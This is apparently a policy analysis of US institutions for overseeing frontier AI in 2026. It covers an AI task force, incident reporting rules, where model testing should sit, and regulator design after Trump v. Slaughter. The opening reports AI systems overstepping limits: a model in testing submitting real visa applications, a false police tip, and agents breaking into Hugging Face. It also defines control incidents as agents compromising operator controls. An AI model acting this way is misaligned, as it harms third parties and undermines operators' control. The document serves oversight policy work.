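The task force faced its first case before it held a formal meeting. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The company was testing the model on a practice copy of the form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model found the real form when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about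 a murder in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

On October 9 the task force's leaders responded with a statement to all AI companies. They told the companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said the process was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, described this as the end of an approach that had been voluntary at least in name. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort to exert more power over the companies.

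The demand almost certainly has no legal force of its own. The statement cites no statute. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord, but that is voluntary and covers only six companies, whereas the demand covers all of them. Neither a task force nor an executive order can create a duty for a private company. On October 16 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on the same subject.

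A company that ignored the demand would still take a risk. The Commerce Department could send it an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Agencies could require reports in their contracts. Ferguson's FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid them. Each step would require a separate legal decision, and the FTC would probably need months or years to win a case.

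State law fills a little of the gap. California requires large developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules don't require an independent investigation. The public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government testers and the companies involved, which GovAI takes as a sign that existing reporting rules have serious gaps.

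According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by mid-November the task force had advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to report incidents voluntarily. Emergent is a software company, and its article gives conflicting dates for the meeting, so the claim needs better support. If it is right, the administration itself now treats reporting as voluntary.

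Some protection makes sense because, as Hoefer notes, engineers can learn from a candid report what failed, but a prosecutor or plaintiff can also learn what the company knew and when. The task force can offer less protection than the Year 2000 council could, though. Agencies can promise to hold back their own penalties, but only Congress can shield a company from private lawsuits nationwide, as it partly did in 1998.

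The October guidance is more useful on what to report. It defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions without instructions and compromising the controls its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance treats a case differently if an attacker tricked the agent into acting. It also covers near misses and asks companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

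The 20 incomplete visa applications look like a control incident under this definition. A developer that discovered a control incident today could report it to the agencies behind the guidance, to Michael's system at the Pentagon, or to both. Someone needs to choose a single place for these reports before a more damaging incident occurs.

### A chair who also runs an agency

When Trump gave him the task force, Clayton was already overseeing 18 intelligence organisations as director of national intelligence. He now also leads broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

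The best-known precedent is Henry Kissinger, who was already national security adviser when President Nixon made him secretary of state in September 1973. On the night of October 24, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Kissinger chaired the meeting that put American forces around the world on higher alert. Nixon did not attend. Having one person in both jobs made the decision quick, and the Soviet Union did not send the troops that Washington feared. But it left Nixon without a neutral adviser. In November 1975 President Ford gave the adviser's job to Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, turned down the same combination when John Bolton left as national security adviser in September 2019, though he was on good terms with President Trump.

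Clayton's role is narrower than Kissinger's was. He chairs one task force on one subject, and the NSC can still hear appeals. There is also a good case for choosing him. As director of national intelligence, he is by law the president's main adviser on intelligence, so he has regular reasons to see Trump. The Senate has confirmed him, and he can expect to testify before it. He can find out whether foreign hackers want a model, and his agencies can protect a developer's secrets. He oversaw FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, which would help if the companies set up a similar body of their own. Unlike the secretary of commerce, he is not responsible for promoting sales of American technology.

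But his agencies have their own interests in AI. They want to use the best models, and they sometimes want to keep a software flaw secret so they can use it for spying. If their dispute with Commerce over who should test new models came before the task force, Clayton would chair a meeting in which his own agencies were a party. Companies and their users may also be wary of giving detailed reports on American systems to the head of the intelligence agencies.

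Clayton and the vice chairs would also be short of time. A war or a terrorist attack would rightly take up most of Clayton's day, and each vice chair also has an agency to run. In the water-plant case, CAISI's testers would need an answer within three weeks, but the people deciding could perhaps spend only a few hours on it. A full-time deputy could prepare the decision, and another member could take over as chair whenever the intelligence agencies were party to a dispute.

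### The five tests

| Test | Year 2000 council | Sacks's post | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Good. The chair was an assistant to the president | Good, but it depended on a personal relationship | Good for its leaders. Testers have to go through them |
| Mission conflict | Low. Almost everyone wanted the repairs | High. He promoted the industry and invested in it | Moderate to high. It has to protect Americans and keep the country ahead |
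| Expertise | Small staff, with engineers in the departments | Strong on the industry, weak on testing | Strong on foreign threats. It depends on other offices for testing |
| Legal powers | None over companies | None over companies | None as a group. Some members have powers of their own |
| Durability | Closed in 2000 as planned | Left no office behind | Trump can end it at any time |

The task force does best on access. A warning that reaches Clayton can reach Trump or Wiles the same day, much faster than a paper that has to clear several layers of NSC staff. But a warning from CAISI starts in the Commerce Department, whose secretary is not one of the task force's four leaders and could hold it back. The NSC's rule that one formal objection sends a case upwards would help, especially if it also covered the head of the testing unit.

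On mission conflict, the task force is better than Sacks's post because no single person speaks for it. Bessent favours more oversight than Michael does, and Kupor came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. People with such different views can argue usefully, but the president will hear both sides only if someone writes down the losing side's case.

The group has legal powers, but they are badly matched to the danger. Ferguson can pursue a company for deceiving its customers, and Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, but neither can stop a dangerous release that the company has described honestly. To stop one, the task force would have to persuade the secretary of commerce to sign a letter, on the same disputed legal basis as in June.

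A temporary arrangement is an advantage when the job itself ends, as Koskinen's did. The task force has a deadline for its report, but the dangers it is studying will still exist on February 13. As with the White House AI Council, work that a department has taken over is the most likely to outlast the group. Michael's reporting system is the part of the task force most worth keeping, and it will need a permanent budget and staff who stay when he leaves.

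## Placing model testing in Commerce, an intelligence agency or a new regulator

When a task force asks for tests of a dangerous model, a department has to run them, and in 2026 officials fought over which department that should be. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, was already testing models. National security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to do more of the testing, and some members of Congress wanted a new regulator with the power to block a model's release.

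### What testers need

Testers checking whether a model can hack a water plant need a version with few or no safeguards, because safeguards can hide an ability that a determined attacker would uncover. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses CAISI. Anyone who stole such a version would have a powerful hacking tool with few limits, so the testers' computers have to be at least as secure as the developer's.

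Testers also need engineers who can build software around a model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 bugs it had found with Anthropic's Mythos and other models. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, reports that Mozilla gave much of the credit to its own software for steering the models and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla had already used this approach with older models to find many serious flaws. A tester who only typed questions into a model would probably underestimate what it can do.

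Some tests also require security clearances. To check whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know classified information. No law compels developers to hand over their models, so before sharing them, developers have to trust that testers won't leak their methods. A White House office that borrows its staff for a year or two would struggle to meet all these requirements.

### From Mythos to the cancelled order

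Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May. Officials could therefore no longer treat the danger as limited to one company.

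CAISI was in a weak position to respond. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

The Office of the National Cyber Director was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. The office also proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence.

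On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 8 CAISI removed the announcement from its website. Nobody told the staff why, according to The Next Web, but people who spoke to the Washington Post mentioned "sensitivity" at the White House.

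Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, in the Post, described the dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides, which one person called a "knife fight". A third group in the administration thought any regulation would slow American companies down.

The third group prevailed at first. On May 21 Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI at the last minute, saying it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Under the draft, the government would have asked developers for up to 90 days with a new model, and the final order cut this to 30, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition after the change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*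 (2026).

Accounts differ on whether CAISI lost a formal mandate when the order was rewritten. The Next Web says the cancelled draft included one. But the signed order gives CAISI no mandate, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that it is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. An earlier draft may have included the mandate, or The Next Web may be mistaken.

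### What the June order says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order never mentions CAISI. It divides the work as follows.

| Office | Role under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models are "covered frontier models"; helps design the classified tests and the voluntary framework |
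| Treasury | Helps design the tests and the framework; leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws |
| Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency | Helps design the tests and the framework; issues binding directives on the defence of civilian agencies' computers |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Give advice on the tests, the framework and which models to cover |
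| Commerce, through the director of NIST | Gives advice on the tests and the framework, but has no listed role in deciding which models to cover |
| Energy | None |

Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as banks or utilities, that will get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

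The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, not its public release. If the company in the water-plant case gave its model to utilities first, the government could have the model for up to 30 days before that, and the utilities could then start fixing their flaws before the public launch. But the order sets no period for a company that releases a model directly to the public.

The order also doesn't specify what happens if testers find something alarming. The Brennan Center points out that a developer could apparently release its model even if the testers hadn't finished or still objected. The tests also measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might never count as a covered frontier model.

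The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, one of the three agencies designing the tests, had lost about a third of its staff and had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office. The NSA, another of the three, had mostly escaped cuts, but the administration had purged its leadership in 2025.

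In practice CAISI kept a larger role than the order suggests. By October Commerce was managing the voluntary reviews of new models. The department has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's page on the centre says it will "lead unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. That leaves the classified tests to the NSA and its partners. The division is sensible, but the administration did not publicly explain it.

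### CAISI's staff, money and results

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer says that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. CAISI's small team is widely thought to include some of the best technical people in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

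By May 5 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Their quality is hard to judge because few of the results are public. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Developers choose what to include in these documents, and CAISI may have reported its findings in confidence. Even so, the comparison suggests that the British testers got more done with their larger budget.

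In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, said CAISI would probably keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed report on a model's weaknesses can help attackers. But Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own party, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

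CAISI did publish again, but every model assessment that NIST has listed since June concerns a Chinese model. In July CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or carry out hacking operations. That finding is useful, but an American water company is at least as likely to face an attacker using an American model.

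CAISI also changed heads again in July, when Fall left after about three months and the director of NIST took over temporarily. In a letter to the secretary of commerce, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China called Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ousting in another (Khanna, 2026). Frequent changes of leadership make it harder to hire experts who could earn far more at a developer, and for companies to know whether a promise of confidentiality will be kept.

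### The case for the intelligence agencies

The NSA has one of the government's largest groups of hacking experts. They already have clearances and secure computers, so they could start difficult tests sooner than a civilian office that had to hire people and wait months for their clearances. They can also compare a model with the tools that foreign hackers use. If the water-plant model found a flaw that Chinese or Russian hackers were already exploiting, the NSA might be the only agency that knew they were exploiting it.

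The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, which places technical experts in government jobs. Horizon adds that the NSA's director is responsible for protecting the government's classified and military networks. He therefore has a direct interest in learning early what a new model can do to them.

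But hacking is only one of the dangers. Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should take part in testing but shouldn't be in charge of it, partly because the NSA isn't expert in biological and chemical weapons. It also has no special knowledge of why a model might act against its instructions.

The NSA may also be tempted to keep the software flaws a model finds and use them for spying. It says it has disclosed most such flaws, but a developer might reasonably worry that the agency would use a model submitted for a safety check to help plan an operation.

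### The case for civilian testers

Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating if the intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the results as a weapon. The fear about American companies looks exaggerated so far. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported the June order, and people at the leading developers told Axios in May that they were cooperating with the White House's plans. The developers had good commercial reasons to cooperate, especially after the export-control letter to Anthropic on June 12.

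The argument about foreign trust is stronger, though there is little direct evidence for it. A government deciding whether to let its hospitals use an American model would probably trust a standards agency's published test more than an assurance from an organisation that might be spying on it. CAISI can also work openly with foreign testers, as it did on Kimi K3.

A civilian office can keep close ties to intelligence agencies, as Britain's AI institute does. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, as interim director. CAISI has some of the same links. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government, and its May agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Both sides of the dispute could therefore have had much of what they wanted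 with CAISI as the companies' main contact and the NSA running the most secret tests.

The Energy Department's laboratories could test models for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons risks. The three that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and long experience with all of these dangers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested Energy in mid-2025 as one possible place for this work. Energy also leads much of the government's effort to speed up science with AI, so its secretary would have a conflict of interest too.

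### OpenAI's proposal

In the week of the June order, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said the company would try to persuade Trump to give the evaluations to CAISI, which he said had the "sophisticated testing" the job needed. He also wanted clear criteria for when a model would attract the NSA's attention, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

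Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, and developers could not opt out, according to *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. But CAISI could only recommend fixes. It could not approve or block a release, as the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions points out.

OpenAI has an interest in this arrangement. It has worked with CAISI since 2024, knows its staff and would face no veto. Compulsory tests would also apply to competitors that now avoid them. The plan would create a single national system based on laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would be easier for a large company to follow than a different law in every state.

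None of this makes the proposal wrong. Compulsory testing would be a real burden on OpenAI, and Uren, who has no similar stake, also opposes giving all the testing to the intelligence agencies. The lack of a veto deserves the most suspicion. In the water-plant case, CAISI could advise the company to wait for the utilities, but the company could still release the model on schedule.

### Does Commerce have a mission conflict?

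Commerce describes its mission as creating "the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the 2025 AI Action Plan involve the department, including promoting AI exports, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The commerce secretary oversees both testing AI models and helping to sell them.

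The conflict extends to CAISI. Its official duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. A tester who finds a serious flaw in an American model may give a foreign government a good reason to regulate it. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

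Still, Commerce has long restricted sales. Its Bureau of Industry and Security blocks exports that could help foreign militaries, often against the wishes of the companies involved. The department also forced Anthropic's models offline in June.

That episode is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence than some others. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its findings seem to have made little difference. Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed Commerce to restore access.

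The worst damage to CAISI in 2026 came from the White House. It removed Burns and stopped the publication of test results, and its objections seem to have led to the removal of the May announcement. Moving CAISI to Energy or the Pentagon would take it away from the export promoters but leave it just as exposed to the president's staff. A statute might protect it better by requiring it to publish its findings, except for secrets, and to send them to Congress and the secretary at the same time.

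Congress has considered modest steps in that direction. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A House spending rule prevented members from adding more money. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it inside Commerce. CAISI would license private auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

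### Three bills for a regulator

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. All three would place a regulator in Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. This table draws on their comparison of the proposals.

| Proposal | Main supporter | What sets it apart |
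|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some harm to outsiders and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

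The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since Obernolte introduced it in July with Trahan among its cosponsors. That version set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments so that companies would not face different laws in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would let states go further than the federal rules, which may please people who want strict rules but removes one of developers' main reasons to support a federal law.

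Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the water-plant model without approval, so a slow regulator would delay the launch. If the government could only block a model, the launch would go ahead unless the regulator acted in time. Compulsory approval is therefore safer when the testers are overloaded, but it also delays harmless models, which wait in the same queue, and that queue could be long with CAISI's present budget. Kevin Hassett, the NEC director, got into trouble in May for describing a similar system.

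The SAFE AI Act would get information to the government earliest, because an evaluator working inside the company might learn about the model's hacking ability months before the launch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them after several years so they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect. An AI regulator would need a similar rule and would also have to stop its evaluators from taking jobs at the companies they had watched.

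The draft's liability rule covers a model's unintended actions against third parties. This would give developers a financial reason to protect people who aren't their customers, which they mostly lack now. The rule would do less about a criminal who deliberately used a model to attack a plant, unless the final text also covered misuse. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

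All three proposals probably place testing in Commerce for practical reasons. CAISI, which is part of the department, already has testers and agreements with developers, and the department has experience licensing exports. Congressional committees also like to give new powers to the departments they oversee. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out her own principles for AI law in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

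A regulator in Commerce would answer to the secretary unless Congress said otherwise. The mission conflict would matter much more than it does for CAISI, because the secretary could overrule a decision to block a model, not just ignore advice. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the final decision to the regulator's head and requiring the secretary to put any objection in writing, but it could not easily protect the regulator's head from the president.

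### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For 90 years, Congress could create a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for good reason. The Supreme Court allowed this in Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Supporters of an independent AI regulator often have this kind of commission in mind.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled Humphrey's Executor by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this restriction violated the separation of powers. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency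 Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) explains the reasoning that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, he must be able to dismiss the principal officers who exercise it. Principal officers are, roughly, those whose only boss is the president.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concludes that the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. A commission that could stop a company from releasing an AI model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its members at will too.

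The Federal Reserve is an exception. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Fed's board. The ruling was narrow and was based on his failure to let her argue her case first, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Modeling an AI commission on the Fed probably wouldn't protect its members from removal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Fed, not ordinary regulators.

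Congress may have more freedom to protect the head of an office from dismissal if the office only tests models. A lawyer could argue that an office that cannot give orders has no executive power, so Congress can protect its head. The head might also be a lower-ranking officer who answers to a cabinet secretary. In Morrison v. Olson (1988), the Supreme Court let Congress protect a special prosecutor on roughly that basis. Neither argument is safe, because the current Court has steadily widened the president's power to dismiss officials.

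A testing office could also sit outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. A similar office could test models with developers' consent and publish the results. But it could not block a release, because the Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

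Congress can also protect a regulator without limiting the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. It can give the regulator its own budget, fix its criteria in law, set deadlines for its decisions and require it to publish its reasons. If a president dismissed a commissioner for blocking a model, the written finding that the model was dangerous would remain, and the Senate would have to approve the replacement. The dismissal would also be public, unlike quiet pressure on a CAISI director.

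These protections have limits. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, an official who looks for waste and abuse in a department. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving that notice. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

The ruling also weakens some of the older evidence on how long agencies last. Lewis found that agencies with fixed terms or members from both parties lasted longer, but his data came from a period when presidents mostly accepted limits on dismissal. A fixed term now probably does little to protect a commissioner from being dismissed before it ends.

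### The five tests

| Test | CAISI in Commerce | NSA | Energy's laboratories | New commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Weak. Warnings pass through NIST and the secretary | Fairly good, through the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence | Moderate. The secretary of energy is on the NSC | Uncertain. The chair has no regular place in White House meetings |
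| Mission conflict | High for the secretary, lower for the testers | Moderate. It may want to use the flaws it finds | Moderate. Energy promotes AI for science | Low if the law gives it only a safety mission |
| Expertise | Strong but very small | Strong on hacking, weak on biology | Strong on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | None until it hires |
| Legal powers | None. The secretary can restrict exports | None over developers. It decides which models the June order covers | None over the release of AI models | Whatever Congress grants |
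| Durability | A department's decision created it, and a secretary can end it | Very strong in practice | Very strong as institutions, weaker for any one programme | A statute, but the president can dismiss the members |

A commission would be the best of the four at blocking a dangerous model, because only Congress can grant that power and a commission need not also promote the industry. It would also take the longest to set up, because Congress would have to pass a law, the Senate would have to confirm the members, and the members would have to hire testers from the same small group of experts that CAISI and the developers want. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened within months of its statute because it took over an existing staff. An AI regulator could do the same with CAISI's testers if they are still in government when Congress acts.

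## Choosing a design and writing its charter

Congress may take years to create a regulator, but the administration has to decide much sooner who does what. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due in February 2027. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the group, has suggested that it might divide AI regulation among several agencies, according to Curi. Dividing the work would make sense because no single office passes all five tests, but someone would then have to write down how the agencies work together.

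A president should first pick the jobs and separate testing from the decision to release, and only then choose the chair, the legal instrument, the staff and budget, and the wording of the charter. A president who picks the chair first will tend to assign whatever jobs suit that person.

### Pick the jobs

The president could put all six jobs in one office. Companies would have one office to contact, and nobody could blame another department for a missed warning. But no office has the legal powers for all six jobs, and one bad appointment could damage them all. Leaving each job with the department that has the legal power to do it avoids both problems, but some dangers may then be no department's responsibility.

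A reasonable compromise is to move only the jobs that nobody does well now. The budget office already writes rules for civilian agencies' use of AI, and several departments have emergency powers, so rule-writing and crisis response can mostly stay where they are. Crisis response needs only a written rule on who leads first and who takes over, to avoid the confused handovers that followed Hurricane Katrina. The jobs left to move are testing, incident reports, policy disputes and restrictions on releases.

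For each job, the designer should be able to write a sentence that names an official, an action and a law, such as "The secretary of commerce may delay the release of a model under..." As of December 2026, no law gives the secretary that power over releases inside the United States. For incident reports, the designer has to choose between Emil Michael's system at the Pentagon and the agencies behind the October guidance.

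### Separate testing from the decision to release

One office could test models and decide whether companies may release them. This would save time, and the person deciding would understand the evidence. The FDA does something similar with drugs. Its own staff review the trial data before it approves a product.

Testers who must also defend delaying a release may adjust their findings to fit the decision they expect. Developers may also share less with an office that can block their product. Assigning testing and the release decision to separate offices reduces both problems, but the handover takes time and the decision-maker can give the testers' findings little weight, as seems to have happened with CAISI's findings before the June action against Anthropic.

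On balance, it is better to separate the testers from the official who decides, provided that the official has to answer the testers in writing. The testers also need their own budget, because NASA's safety staff stayed passive when the shuttle programme paid for much of their work. CAISI is only partly separate, because it reports to the same secretary who would sign a restriction. Until Congress changes this, the president could order CAISI to send its findings to the White House and the secretary at the same time.

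### Choose the convener

The convener calls the meetings and drafts the memo to the president, so the role should not go to an official who is responsible for selling or using the technology. This rules out the secretaries of commerce and defense. Which of the remaining options fits best depends on the president and on the danger being addressed.

The NSC is the best choice if the main worry is foreign hackers or biological weapons, because it has links to the intelligence agencies and a rule on dissent. A dedicated council suits a president who wants to keep AI on his agenda and will take the subject away from other White House offices. A specialist office makes sense if the president wants advisers who can read a test report and Congress will pay for them. A task force can start within days, so it is useful for a job with a clear end or as a temporary measure.

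A deputy shared by the NSC and the NEC would be an easy way to add the economic side. *A New NSC for a New Administration* (Destler and Daalder 2000), a brief for the incoming president, proposed such a post for international economics and recommended that the shared deputy chair every deputies' meeting on the subject. Chairing matters for AI too, because a deputy who only attends can't invite CAISI.

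Destler and Daalder also wanted any NSC unit that grew large and started running operations to move out of the council, preferably to a department. An NSC convener for AI should therefore leave the testing laboratory and the incident desk in departments from the start.

### Choose the legal instrument

A memorandum, an executive order or a statute can establish a convener. The president can sign a memorandum in a day, amend it just as fast and keep parts of it secret. An executive order is almost as quick, and the government normally has to publish it, so companies and Congress can see who is responsible. Either is enough to organise meetings, voluntary tests and the government's own use of AI. Only a statute can require developers to report incidents or delay a release, and it is harder for the next president to undo.

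These instruments work well in sequence. The president can start the meetings and tests by executive order, and Congress can then write a law around an arrangement that already works, as it did with the Peace Corps. An order that covers only the first stage should state which powers it does not grant, so that nobody mistakes a voluntary request to a company for a legal requirement.

Kupor opposes detailed legislation for now. He told Curi that rules based on "a static set of knowledge" could have unintended consequences. That risk is a good reason to keep a particular hacking score out of a statute, since the score could be out of date within a year, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law that lets an official delay a release, gives the company an appeal and leaves the technical criteria to regulations.

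### Fix staff and money

Borrowed staff can start quickly but soon leave, while permanent staff take longer to hire and cost the office more. Destler and Daalder favoured paying NSC staff from White House funds so that they would stay for a whole administration. They also wanted no more than about 45 policy experts across the council, with at most four in each directorate.

Even an AI staff of ten or fifteen would be large by that standard. But four people could hardly prepare meetings and also read test reports on hacking, biology and models that act against instructions. A White House staff of about ten, half of them permanent, seems a fair compromise, with most of the money going to the testers in departments.

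The head of the testing unit also needs authority to spend the unit's budget. In the *AI Action Plan* interview, Statecraft cited reports from May 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was personally approving every contract above $100,000. More than 200 contracts were awaiting his approval at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is also part of Commerce. If the testing unit had 30 days to test a model, a two-week wait for approval to rent computers would use up nearly half that time.

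### Write the charter

The charter turns these choices into duties for named officials. Eight clauses matter most.

| Clause | What it should require |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | The convener reports directly to the president. A named deputy acts when the convener is away |
| Right to call a meeting | Any member, or the head of the testing unit, can require a meeting within two days |
| Dissent | The convener must forward a written objection to the president within one day, in the objector's own words |
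| Access to test results | The convener and every department with a stake receive the full report when the testers' own secretary does |
| Chair with another post | The chair steps aside when his own agency is a party to the dispute. A full-time deputy prepares every decision |
| Deadlines | Each senior level has two days, after which the case moves up automatically |
| Public reporting | Twice a year, the convener publishes the number of tests, serious warnings and objections, and how long decisions took |
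| Review date | An outside reviewer examines the arrangement after a year. The charter stays in force unless the president changes it |

The January 2025 White House memorandum on the NSC is a useful model for the clause on dissent. It requires the Principals Committee to record every vote and staff to write down what the committee did not decide. But only voting members can send a case up to the president. The AI charter should extend this right to the head of the testing unit and limit the objection to perhaps two pages, so that the president might read it.

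The same memorandum is a poor model for deadlines. A member who thinks the minutes are wrong has three business days to complain, and officials can then spend a week on a correction before he appeals to the chief of staff. An argument over what a meeting decided could still be unresolved when a release is due. The AI charter should let the decision take effect while officials correct the record.

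Deadlines can also be too short. Dean Ball, the former OSTP adviser, told Statecraft that he received memos with almost no context and two hours to clear them. An official could use such a deadline to get a decision past people who would object. At least one working day to read a test report would help, except when an attack is already under way.

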